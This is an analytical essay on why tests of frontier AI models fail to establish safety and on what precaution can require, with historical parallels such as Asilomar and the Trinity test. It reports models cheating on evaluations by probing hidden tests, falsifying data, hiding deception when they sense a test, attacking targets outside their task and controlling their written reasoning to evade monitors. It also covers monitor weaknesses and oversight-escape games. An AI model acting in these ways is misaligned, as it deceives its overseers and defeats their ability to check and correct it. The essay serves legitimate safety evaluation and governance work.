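A model that can complete long projects without help could speed up AI research, or keep itself running where its developer did not want it to. METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident, tries to measure this ability with a "time horizon". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that testers give a model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. They estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that it is not how long the model can keep running.

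This worked reasonably well for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated its horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. The range was wide, starting at 1 hour 15 minutes, but even its upper end was only 5 hours 50 minutes.

In June 2026 the method failed to produce a figure that METR regards as a robust measurement. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task the model hid code in its practice submissions to find out what the secret final tests contained, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which put the horizon at about 11.3 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). Counting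 them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion was probably right, but reasoning from a trend is least reliable when a model departs from it, and tests should catch sudden jumps in ability.

A 50 per cent success rate is also an arbitrary standard for danger. An attacker who can keep trying may need a much lower rate. If a model succeeds at a task 10 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. But a covert operation that a single mistake would expose needs a success rate well above 50 per cent, so the 50 per cent horizon would overstate that threat.

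The cheating gave METR some information about the model's intentions, or at least about how it tends to behave. METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI's staff would also notice something worse. METR added that it might be more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could be hiding their misbehaviour.

### When a model recognises the test

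Researchers call a model scheming when it pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Testers look for this by giving the model a chance to deceive somebody and watching what it does. Such a test can fail if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports a study with Apollo Research, a group that specialises in tests for deception. The researchers trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information in more than 180 situations unlike those used in training. The rate of these covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

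The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested. To see whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed thoughts about being tested and decreased when they added such thoughts. This awareness could explain the whole improvement in o3 only if it suppressed about 97 per cent of the covert actions the model would otherwise have taken. That seems unlikely, but the awareness may well explain part of the improvement. On prompts closer to ordinary use, the same training reduced deception by only about half, from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent, although OpenAI measured this differently and cautions against a direct comparison.

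A year later the problem had grown. When Apollo tested Astra before its release, the model's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1 per cent of samples, and in 50.6 per cent when it was set to reason for as long as possible. The figure for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7 per cent at the lower of the two settings. These figures count only cases where the possibility appeared in the written reasoning, so the true shares could be higher.

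Astra's behaviour in those tests looked much better than its predecessor's. In one simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo still thought that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's real aims, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing.

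Evaluation awareness can produce false alarms as well as misses. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated world, and Astra sometimes attacked software projects there that were outside the exercise. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake. If it attacked only targets it had correctly identified as fake, the test overstates how dangerous Astra is. But the institute notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions, so a model that misbehaves only when it believes its surroundings are simulated can still cause harm.

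Even a perfect score is limited evidence that a model is safe. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI planted tempting targets in some of its hardest hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards removed, mounted a substantial attack on them 55.4 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. A model with a failure rate r has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of showing no failure in n independent trials, which falls below 5 per cent once r is greater than about 3/n. In one version of Apollo's data task, where the instructions explained the harm that false data would do, Astra had no failures in 20,000 runs. That rules out a failure rate above roughly 0.015 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If people gave the model 10 million similar tasks a day, it could still fail 1,500 times a day. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, and the result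 would apply only to situations like the ones tested.

### Reading what the model writes

A reasoning model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, is one of the best tools for finding out why the model did something. Monitors, usually other AI models, read it for signs of cheating or deception. This monitoring works only if the model needs to write its reasoning down and does not disguise it.

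In September 2026 OpenAI reported that both conditions had weakened. Astra wrote shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes nearly empty ones, and often left out the evidence a monitor needed. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. Astra was also much better at controlling its written reasoning. When researchers gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of medium-length cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 1.7 per cent. When told to think about something other than the history question it was answering, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer.

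OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. If a harmful task requires a lot of reasoning, the model probably still has to write some of it where a monitor can see it. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, so they show that it can do so but not that it would without being told to. OpenAI released the model partly because it broke fewer rules than GPT-5.6 Sol in other tests, but those tests are harder to trust when the model recognises them and its reasoning reveals less.

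Astra's design has also worried outsiders. Its looped Transformer passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so it can do more computation before writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI was fairly confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but was still investigating what did.

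Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a model so that they don't have to rely on its written reasoning. They can already find some patterns of activity that correspond to particular ideas. In 2024 a team at Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in almost every conversation. The team also found patterns connected with deception.

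Researchers cannot yet reliably tell from a model's internal activity whether it is being deceptive. A pattern connected with deception may also become active when a model reads a crime novel, and researchers have identified only some of the patterns in any large model. A suspicious pattern is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one does not show that a model is safe. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra stresses the need for methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought, and the company is studying whether monitoring internal activity could be an alternative.

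### When the test causes the harm

Several of the 2026 incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, began during evaluations. To find out whether a model will misuse an ability, testers have to give it a realistic opportunity to do so. They also often remove the safeguards ordinary users face, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. This can make the tested version more dangerous than the one sold to the public.

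Testers can reduce the danger by sealing the model off, but this makes the test less realistic. In the UK institute's hacking exercises, other AI models simulated every network response, so Astra, the model being tested, could not reach a real system. Astra sometimes noticed mistakes in the simulation. A live network would have been more convincing, but it would have exposed real people to the model's attacks.

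Stricter containment can also delay testing. In August 2026, OpenAI said that many training and testing jobs involving Astra were still on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. It moved safety work first, which limited the delay.

Biological tests carry a different risk, since they may teach people something dangerous. In its 2024 study, OpenAI used a different biological agent for each task to limit what any participant could learn, and it kept the questions and most of the marking scheme secret. This secrecy is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions were good.

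### Are the tests getting better?

The tests have improved a great deal in some ways. Biological studies went from a dozen students with no comparison group to a randomised laboratory trial within a few years. On 6 November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced an exam of 100 routine laboratory tasks that uses raw experimental data, including the ambiguous images and conflicting observations that published papers tend to leave out. Britain is also setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

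OpenAI has also found a way to make behavioural tests more realistic. It took 54,218 coding jobs that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last step, while another AI model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. When an AI judge compared real records with Astra's simulated ones, it mistook the simulated record for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, not far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6 per cent of these jobs, far less often than in Apollo's tests. Leaving out the jobs where either model did so made little difference to the comparison, so this is some of the better evidence that Astra really behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

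Testers have begun to measure how often their detectors fail. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do an ordinary coding job while secretly sabotaging the company's systems, for example by switching off monitoring. Because the testers knew that sabotage had taken place, they could count how often a monitor missed it. A sensitive monitor with access to the model's actions and reasoning caught almost every case, but it was designed with little concern for false alarms. That is acceptable in an experiment but not in a system that summons the security team. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority needed to summon that team. This kind of experiment is the closest AI testing comes to checking a gas detector against a known mixture of gas and air, though a model ordered to commit sabotage may act differently from one with its own aims.

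There has been less progress in making tests independent of developers. Developers do most of the testing of their own models, and Astra's monitors and judges were OpenAI models. Outside testers depend on the developer for access. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists assessments for OpenAI and Meta. Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models, but it had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

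METR did have access to it, under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. It therefore warns the public not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight. It also says that a conventional test before release cannot establish whether models are merely learning to evade their monitors, because finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

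## What can precaution require when no test can detect the danger?

Today's tests can find some dangers in an AI system but cannot show that it has none. Yet many of AI companies' safety promises depend on tests. An if-then commitment is a promise to apply a stated safeguard once a test shows that a model has reached a stated capability. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives this example: if a model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get such help from it. If the safeguard will not be ready in time, the developer delays the release or the training. Such a rule is appealing largely because people who disagree about whether the danger is close can still agree on it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published safety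 policies for their most advanced models.

### No trigger and no exit

An if-then commitment takes effect only once someone shows that its condition has been met. If a model can help a novice make a weapon, but the trial has too few participants to detect this, the developer keeps its commitment without applying any safeguards.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, found several causes of this problem, working mainly from the first version of Anthropic's policy. Companies had not rigorously justified their numerical thresholds. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, has fundamental limits. Developers also faced too little accountability for wrongly classing a dangerous model as safe. This lack of accountability matters most where tests are weak, because the developer bears the burden of a false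 alarm while the public suffers most of the harm from a missed danger.

Tests can still give a developer reason to hold back a model if they show that it is worse than the one before it. The blogger thezvi, quoting the Wall Street Journal, writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived users more than GPT-6 Astra had and was too ready to go beyond its task without asking. OpenAI didn't have to define how much deception is dangerous to make that decision. But a new model can pass this kind of comparison and still be dangerous if the older model was dangerous too, or if the tests don't look for the danger.

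Deciding when to end a pause raises a similar problem. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said that its largest planned training run would stay on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", but did not say which evidence or how much. Its September pause ended after it had repaired its defences and, as The Straits Times reported, barred training runs from the internet. These changes are good reasons to trust the safeguards around the models more, but they are not evidence that the models had become safer.

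Without a test, a government also has to treat safe and dangerous systems alike. If five out of 100 systems are dangerous and nobody can tell which, the government can either stop all 100 and lose the benefits of the 95 safe ones, or allow all 100, including the five dangerous ones. Developers have less reason to be careful, too, because a company that spends an extra year on safety gets the same treatment as one that doesn't.

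Developers can sometimes use a pause to build the test they need to end it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff were using for long tasks, which failed in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. This is roughly what a pause should achieve, but the new evaluations came from failures that people had seen and survived, and nobody can build a test for catastrophic harm that way.

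### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why it can be better to delay an irreversible decision. If a government floods a valley for a reservoir, it cannot get the valley back, but if it waits, it can still build the dam next year. When it expects to learn something useful by waiting, such as how much people value the valley, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value. Officials who compare only the average costs and benefits of building today leave this value out, so they build too readily.

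An example with invented numbers shows how this works for AI. A system has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. It brings benefits of 30 either way, but a dangerous one also causes a catastrophe that costs 1,000. Building it now is worth

30 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −20

Abandoning it is worth 0, so a government with only these two choices should abandon it. Now suppose the government can also pay 5 to delay until researchers have developed a test, which catches a share q of dangerous systems and never stops a safe one. With probability 0.95 the system is safe, passes and brings 30. With probability 0.05 × (1 − q) it is dangerous, slips through and brings 30 − 1,000 = −970. Delay is therefore worth

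0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × (1 − q) × 970 − 5 = 23.5 − 48.5(1 − q)

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | −20 |
| Abandon | 0 |
| Delay for a test that catches every dangerous system | 23.5 |
| Delay for a test that catches three-quarters | 11.4 |
| Delay for a test that catches half | −0.75 |
| Delay for a test that catches none | −25 |

Delay is better than abandonment only if q is above about 52 per cent. The bottom row assumes that the government builds any system that passes, however bad the test is. A government that learned its test was useless should instead abandon the system and lose only the 5 it had spent.

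False alarms matter much less here. If the test also stops a share f of safe systems, the value of delay falls by 28.5 × f. Even if a test that caught every dangerous system also rejected four out of five safe ones, waiting for it would still be better than giving up.

The harder question is whether a test will ever arrive. Suppose delay costs 5 a year, and each year researchers have a chance r of producing a test that makes no mistakes. They will need 1/r years on average, so the expected cost of waiting is 5/r. The test is worth 28.5 when it comes, so waiting is worthwhile if r is above 5/28.5, or about 18 per cent a year. A research programme with a 5 per cent chance of success each year would not justify the wait.

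The basic argument for waiting assumes that people will learn more about the risks whether or not anyone builds the thing in question. That assumption is reasonable for a decision about developing a valley but doubtful for AI, where researchers have learned much of what they know by building models and studying them. If they could discover the danger only by building the system itself, they would learn nothing about it by waiting. OpenAI took a middle course in August 2026, when it ran smaller-scale training and evaluations while its largest run was on hold. This helps if small models misbehave in the same ways as large ones, but much less if the danger appears only above some threshold of capability.

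### Computing power as a stand-in

Lawmakers who want a trigger now have mostly chosen one that does not measure danger at all, which is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and several American rules have used 10²⁶. A common rule of thumb for estimating the number is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

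where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. A model with 400 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts it above the European threshold and below the American one.

A developer knows how much compute a training run will use before it begins, when no dangerous model yet exists. The model cannot lower that figure by underperforming, as it can with a test score. Rules that apply only above a compute threshold exempt most universities and small companies, which use far less.

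But computing power is only an indirect measure of ability, and developers get more ability from the same amount every year. Suppose better methods halve the operations needed for a given ability each year. A model that needs 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would need only 5 × 10²⁵ in three years, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover it today but miss it then. The count also leaves out the computing that a reasoning model uses after training, while it works on an answer. A small model that specialises in biology could be dangerous far below either threshold. These faults are tolerable if the threshold only decides who must run tests and guard their models against theft, but they would make it a poor basis for a ban.

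OpenAI has proposed a measure that is closer to ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, the company suggested shared standards based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and lower is better. Under the proposal, a developer could continue past each capability threshold only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI gave no figure for any threshold.

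OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. OpenAI's published figures came from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Perplexity may well follow ability more closely than computing power does, but a regulator could verify computing power more easily, from records of chips and electricity.

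### When nobody can rule the danger out

A developer can also change what triggers its safeguards. Under an ordinary if-then commitment, they apply once a test shows that the model has a dangerous ability, but a more cautious developer applies them once its tests can no longer rule that ability out.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) measures to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had ruled this out for earlier models but could no longer do so. The measures combine stronger protection against theft of the model's weights with filters aimed at requests for help with such weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its users, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it said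 it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

By the end of 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model might reach the "High" level, according to a short Bloomberg item about the company's cybersecurity work (Coulton, 2025). On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra "may" have critical hacking ability, and from then on it used software tools to monitor all use of the model, in addition to training and evaluations.

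This approach suits cases where tests can establish only the minimum a model can do. It also costs the company fairly little, because it can still sell the model. By the break-even formula, even a small probability of danger can justify a low-cost measure. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models was too small to settle whether the two decisions were false alarms.

The approach has two weaknesses. The company decides which dangers it can rule out, and it bears the burden of unnecessary safeguards but not the harm from a danger it wrongly rules out. Safeguards also have to match the danger. A filter for questions about pathogens addresses a known danger but does nothing about one that nobody has thought of.

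A further difficulty is that people can disagree about whether a danger is uncertain. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) examines this problem in a separate debate over whether AI systems might be conscious and capable of suffering. Some philosophers want developers to avoid building any system whose consciousness is uncertain. People cannot agree on which systems this rule covers, because some confidently rule out consciousness in today's language models and others do not. The rule therefore does not avoid the need for a test, although it appears to because uncertainty alone triggers it. Using "we cannot rule it out" as a trigger for safeguards has the same flaw in a milder form, since biologists can at least say what help with a weapon would look like, whereas there is no agreed marker of consciousness.

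McClelland's solution is to ask an easier question than whether an AI system is conscious. Sharks see in a single colour, so a biologist can say they have no experience of colour without knowing whether they are conscious. Similarly, an AI system cannot suffer if it has no states that would feel good or bad to a conscious being. The equivalent for dangerous AI is to check for something that a disaster would require. For example, engineers can examine whether a system has any route to the outside world, even though nobody can yet read its aims reliably.

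### Making the developer argue for safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the method comes from safety-critical industries. Like the strong version of the precautionary principle, a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it requires acceptable safety in a particular setting rather than no appreciable risk.

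A developer could argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that the model can be trusted, or that the safeguards would hold even if it could not be trusted. The first argument requires a test of the most a model can do, and the second requires a test of its aims, but neither test exists. The third approach, which researchers call AI control, is the most promising because engineers can attack their own safeguards and see whether they hold. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that nobody had demonstrated a safety case based on AI control by October 2026, and that companies cannot use control techniques to determine when the risk from letting AI do their research has become excessive.

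OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

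The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the guidelines in more detail. Under them, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, track how often it recognises that it is being tested, and decide in advance what level of recognition would block the training run. They should also keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions and have alarms that can stop a run automatically. Setting the blocking level in advance is an improvement because it turns a vague worry about evaluation awareness into a definite condition for stopping training. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's use by staff or customers.

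OpenAI has proposed that several senior managers review the safety case for each training run and that any one of them be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. Their performance reviews would take account of the safety case and any accident. An individual veto is a strong safeguard against one manager's enthusiasm but a weaker one against an error that the whole company is inclined to make, because the reviewers named in the report (such as the head of safety and the chief scientist) all work for OpenAI and would see much the same evidence.

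How much a safety case restrains developers depends on the standard of proof. Demanding the confidence that regulators expect of a nuclear plant amounts to a ban, because no developer can meet that standard at present, while accepting whatever evidence is available restrains nobody. The blogger thezvi doubts that OpenAI's version would be enough but thinks it would be far better than current practice if the company carried it out in full. That seems fair, because writing down the argument shows where evidence is missing, even when nobody can yet supply it.

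### Calculating the chance of losing control

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants AI companies to calculate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. "They have to calculate the percentage," he says in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He and his co-authors call this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project. According to a story they call apocryphal, Compton supported the first test explosion in 1945 after colleagues put the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000.

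Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, made a first attempt at the method. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from escaping oversight. In one game the Houdini hides a flaw in computer code and the Guard looks for it. In another the Houdini plays an AI trying to break out of a fictional company. Engels and colleagues rated the players with the Elo system used in chess, under which the Guard wins with probability

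1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where H and G are the two ratings in that game. Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini wins about 9 per cent of the time.

They then considered a chain, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to work, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose guarding is the easier job, giving a Guard a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, but this Houdini is more able by just enough to cancel that advantage. A single check then works half the time. Two checks, each across half the gap in ability, both work about 58 per cent of the time (0.76 × 0.76). If guarding has no such advantage, splitting the gap lowers the chance of success.

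Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight of a system 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in a debating game, 13.5 per cent in the party game Mafia, 10 per cent in the hidden-code game and 9.4 per cent in the escape game. The debating figure is close to chance, since a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The results do not support PC Gamer's conclusion that there is a 90 per cent chance that highly advanced AI could pose a threat. The escape game was a role-play with a language model as referee, the systems being overseen misbehaved because they were instructed to, and Engels and colleagues describe all their settings as simplified.

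A calculated probability would have real uses. It would force a company to state its assumptions, and others could compare it with existing standards, such as the American limit that Engels and colleagues cite for nuclear reactors, of less than one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation. It could also be turned into a half-life of control. If each new round of oversight fails with probability p and rounds come τ years apart, the chance of still being in control falls to one-half after

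τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

years. With one round a year, that is about 69 years if p is 1 per cent and under seven years if p is 10 per cent.

Estimating p is difficult. Compton's colleagues could work from the physics of nuclear reactions in air, and reactor engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has a comparable theory or record for superintelligence, and Engels and colleagues note that experts' guesses range from negligible to more likely than not. The method is already useful for comparing ways of overseeing AI, but if permission to build depended on it, companies would be tempted to choose assumptions that gave an acceptable answer.

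### Containment that assumes danger

A developer can also treat every new model as dangerous and restrict what it can reach. After the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists similarly matched the containment of each experiment to its suspected hazard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier models should train without live internet access because the company cannot yet rely fully on alignment to prevent harm. OpenAI runs them in restricted environments on isolated machines, cuts the whole cluster off from outside networks, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

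OpenAI applies the same caution to alarms. When its monitoring system signals that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a strong precautionary rule on a small scale, and it works because stopping a job does little harm and staff can restart it the same day.

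A company can contain a model without knowing whether it is dangerous. Containment is also much easier to test than a model's aims, because a company can order its agents to break out and see whether they do. During OpenAI's September pause, its agents found a previously unknown security flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much popular web software uses. The tool's maintainers had fixed the cause in February without knowing it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

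Such a test only covers attackers no more capable than the ones who took part, and a more capable model might find a flaw they missed. Adding layers of protection helps, but less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Three layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in a thousand attempts if their failures were independent, but a model clever enough to get through the first layer is more likely to get through the second. In their review of OpenAI's systems, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and so bypass that layer entirely.

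A contained model is also of little use outside the laboratory, because its benefits depend on access to people, files and networks. OpenAI says that alignment becomes more important as that access grows. Containment makes a dangerous model much safer to study, but the company eventually has to decide whether to give the model that access, and it then needs the evidence that current tests cannot provide.

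### Could anything end the restraint?

Critics of precaution object that if no test can detect the danger, restraint can never end. If a model misbehaves in a test, supporters of restraint call it dangerous, and if it behaves well, they say it recognised the test. No result would count in the model's favour, so the claim that it is dangerous cannot be falsified.

Probability theory supports part of this objection. The probability of danger before a test must equal the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If misbehaviour raises the probability, good behaviour has to lower it. Suppose someone puts the probability of danger at 10 per cent and expects 60 per cent of dangerous models and 30 per cent of safe ones to misbehave. Misbehaviour should raise the figure to about 18 per cent, and good behaviour should lower it to about 6 per cent.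 If dangerous models hide so well that they misbehave exactly as often as safe ones, the result should not change the probability at all. Anyone who thinks good behaviour makes danger more likely must also think misbehaviour makes it less likely. Advocates of restraint can hold any of these views about a given test, but they should say which one before they see the result.

Governments can also say in advance what evidence would persuade them to lift a restriction. A government might promise to lift its restrictions on a class of systems once outside testers had planted 300 acts of sabotage and the developer's monitors had caught every one. That result would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the monitors miss fewer than about 1 per cent of such acts. A company that knows exactly what the testers will plant can train its monitors to find it, so the testers can keep the details secret.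 Critics can also propose a better condition, whereas a restriction that lasts "until it is safe" gives them no specific condition to improve.

OpenAI's November 2026 proposal allows limits to loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows, and it lists monitorability as the first thing to demonstrate. But it does not specify how monitorable a model must be or who would decide.

Supporters of restraint also have good reason to fund work on tests that could detect the danger. In the worked example, a perfect test would be worth 28.5, compared with the 30 that the system would bring if everyone knew it was safe. A government should be willing to spend up to 28.5 on research and delay combined. A pause costs 5 a year, and that money is wasted if nobody is working on a test.

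The research may still fail. If its yearly chance of success falls below 18 per cent, the government should stop waiting and decide whether to build the system or abandon it. In the example, it should abandon the system if the chance of danger is above 3 per cent and build it if the chance is lower. The critics are therefore right that, when the chance of danger is 5 per cent, a failed search for a detector turns a pause into a ban. The government should admit that possibility when it announces the pause.

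## What happened when other technologies were restrained before any harm?

Safety rules usually follow a disaster, as when Texas required odorants in gas after the New London explosion. But in a few cases, scientists or governments restrained a technology before it harmed anyone. These cases give some evidence on whether a pause turns into a ban, as critics fear, and on what is lost by pausing if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

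### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a way to join pieces of DNA from different organisms into a molecule that bacteria could copy, known as recombinant DNA. Biologists often used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. According to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*, people feared that altered *E. coli* could spread disease or even cancer. Nobody had seen this happen or could say how likely it was.

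In April 1974 a group of biologists including Paul Berg of Stanford agreed to ask all researchers to temporarily halt the experiments that looked most dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* reports that these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The halt was voluntary, and scientists widely respected it.

The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted less than a year. In February 1975 Paul Berg brought 134 scientists, a few lawyers and 18 reporters to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The scientists agreed that most of the work could resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. Berg's *Summary Statement* of the meeting put most weight on biological barriers, such as bacteria that could not survive in nature. It also said that people would need to re-examine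 the match between risk and containment from time to time.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into detailed rules in 1976 and relaxed them in stages from the end of the decade, as experiments gave reassuring results. In one series, scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into a laboratory strain of *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria passed on the infection far less readily than the virus did.

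In hindsight, the fear of cancer-spreading bacteria looks like a false alarm. The resulting halt delayed some biologists' work by several months, and precautions that later seemed excessive lasted a few years. The halt did not become a ban, partly because biologists could test whether the danger was real in mice, using bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. It is hard to show that the halt made anyone safer, since the same experiments might have produced equally reassuring results without it.

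### Setting fire to the atmosphere

During the Second World War, some physicists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might start a nuclear fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that would spread around the world. In Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Hans Bethe recalls that his colleague Edward Teller had Emil Konopinski, who was skilled at calculations, work on the problem.

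A 1946 Los Alamos National Laboratory report, written after the first test, shows how the argument works. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces more energy than it loses. Hot air loses energy mainly through radiation from its electrons. The physicists calculated both rates, assuming the most dangerous plausible value where they lacked measurements. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. They called it disquieting that the margin shrank as the temperature rose, falling below threefold at the hottest temperatures they considered. Such temperatures would require much larger bombs than anyone was then considering, according to the passages quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

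The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They added that their argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, which "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

Nobody restrained the Trinity nuclear test, which took place on 16 July 1945. Enrico Fermi broke the tension by offering colleagues a bet on whether it would ignite the atmosphere. Discover magazine quotes a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, in which Arthur Compton says he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. The researchers who want AI companies to make a similar calculation put his limit at 3 in 100,000, which is ten times higher, so neither figure is a strong precedent.

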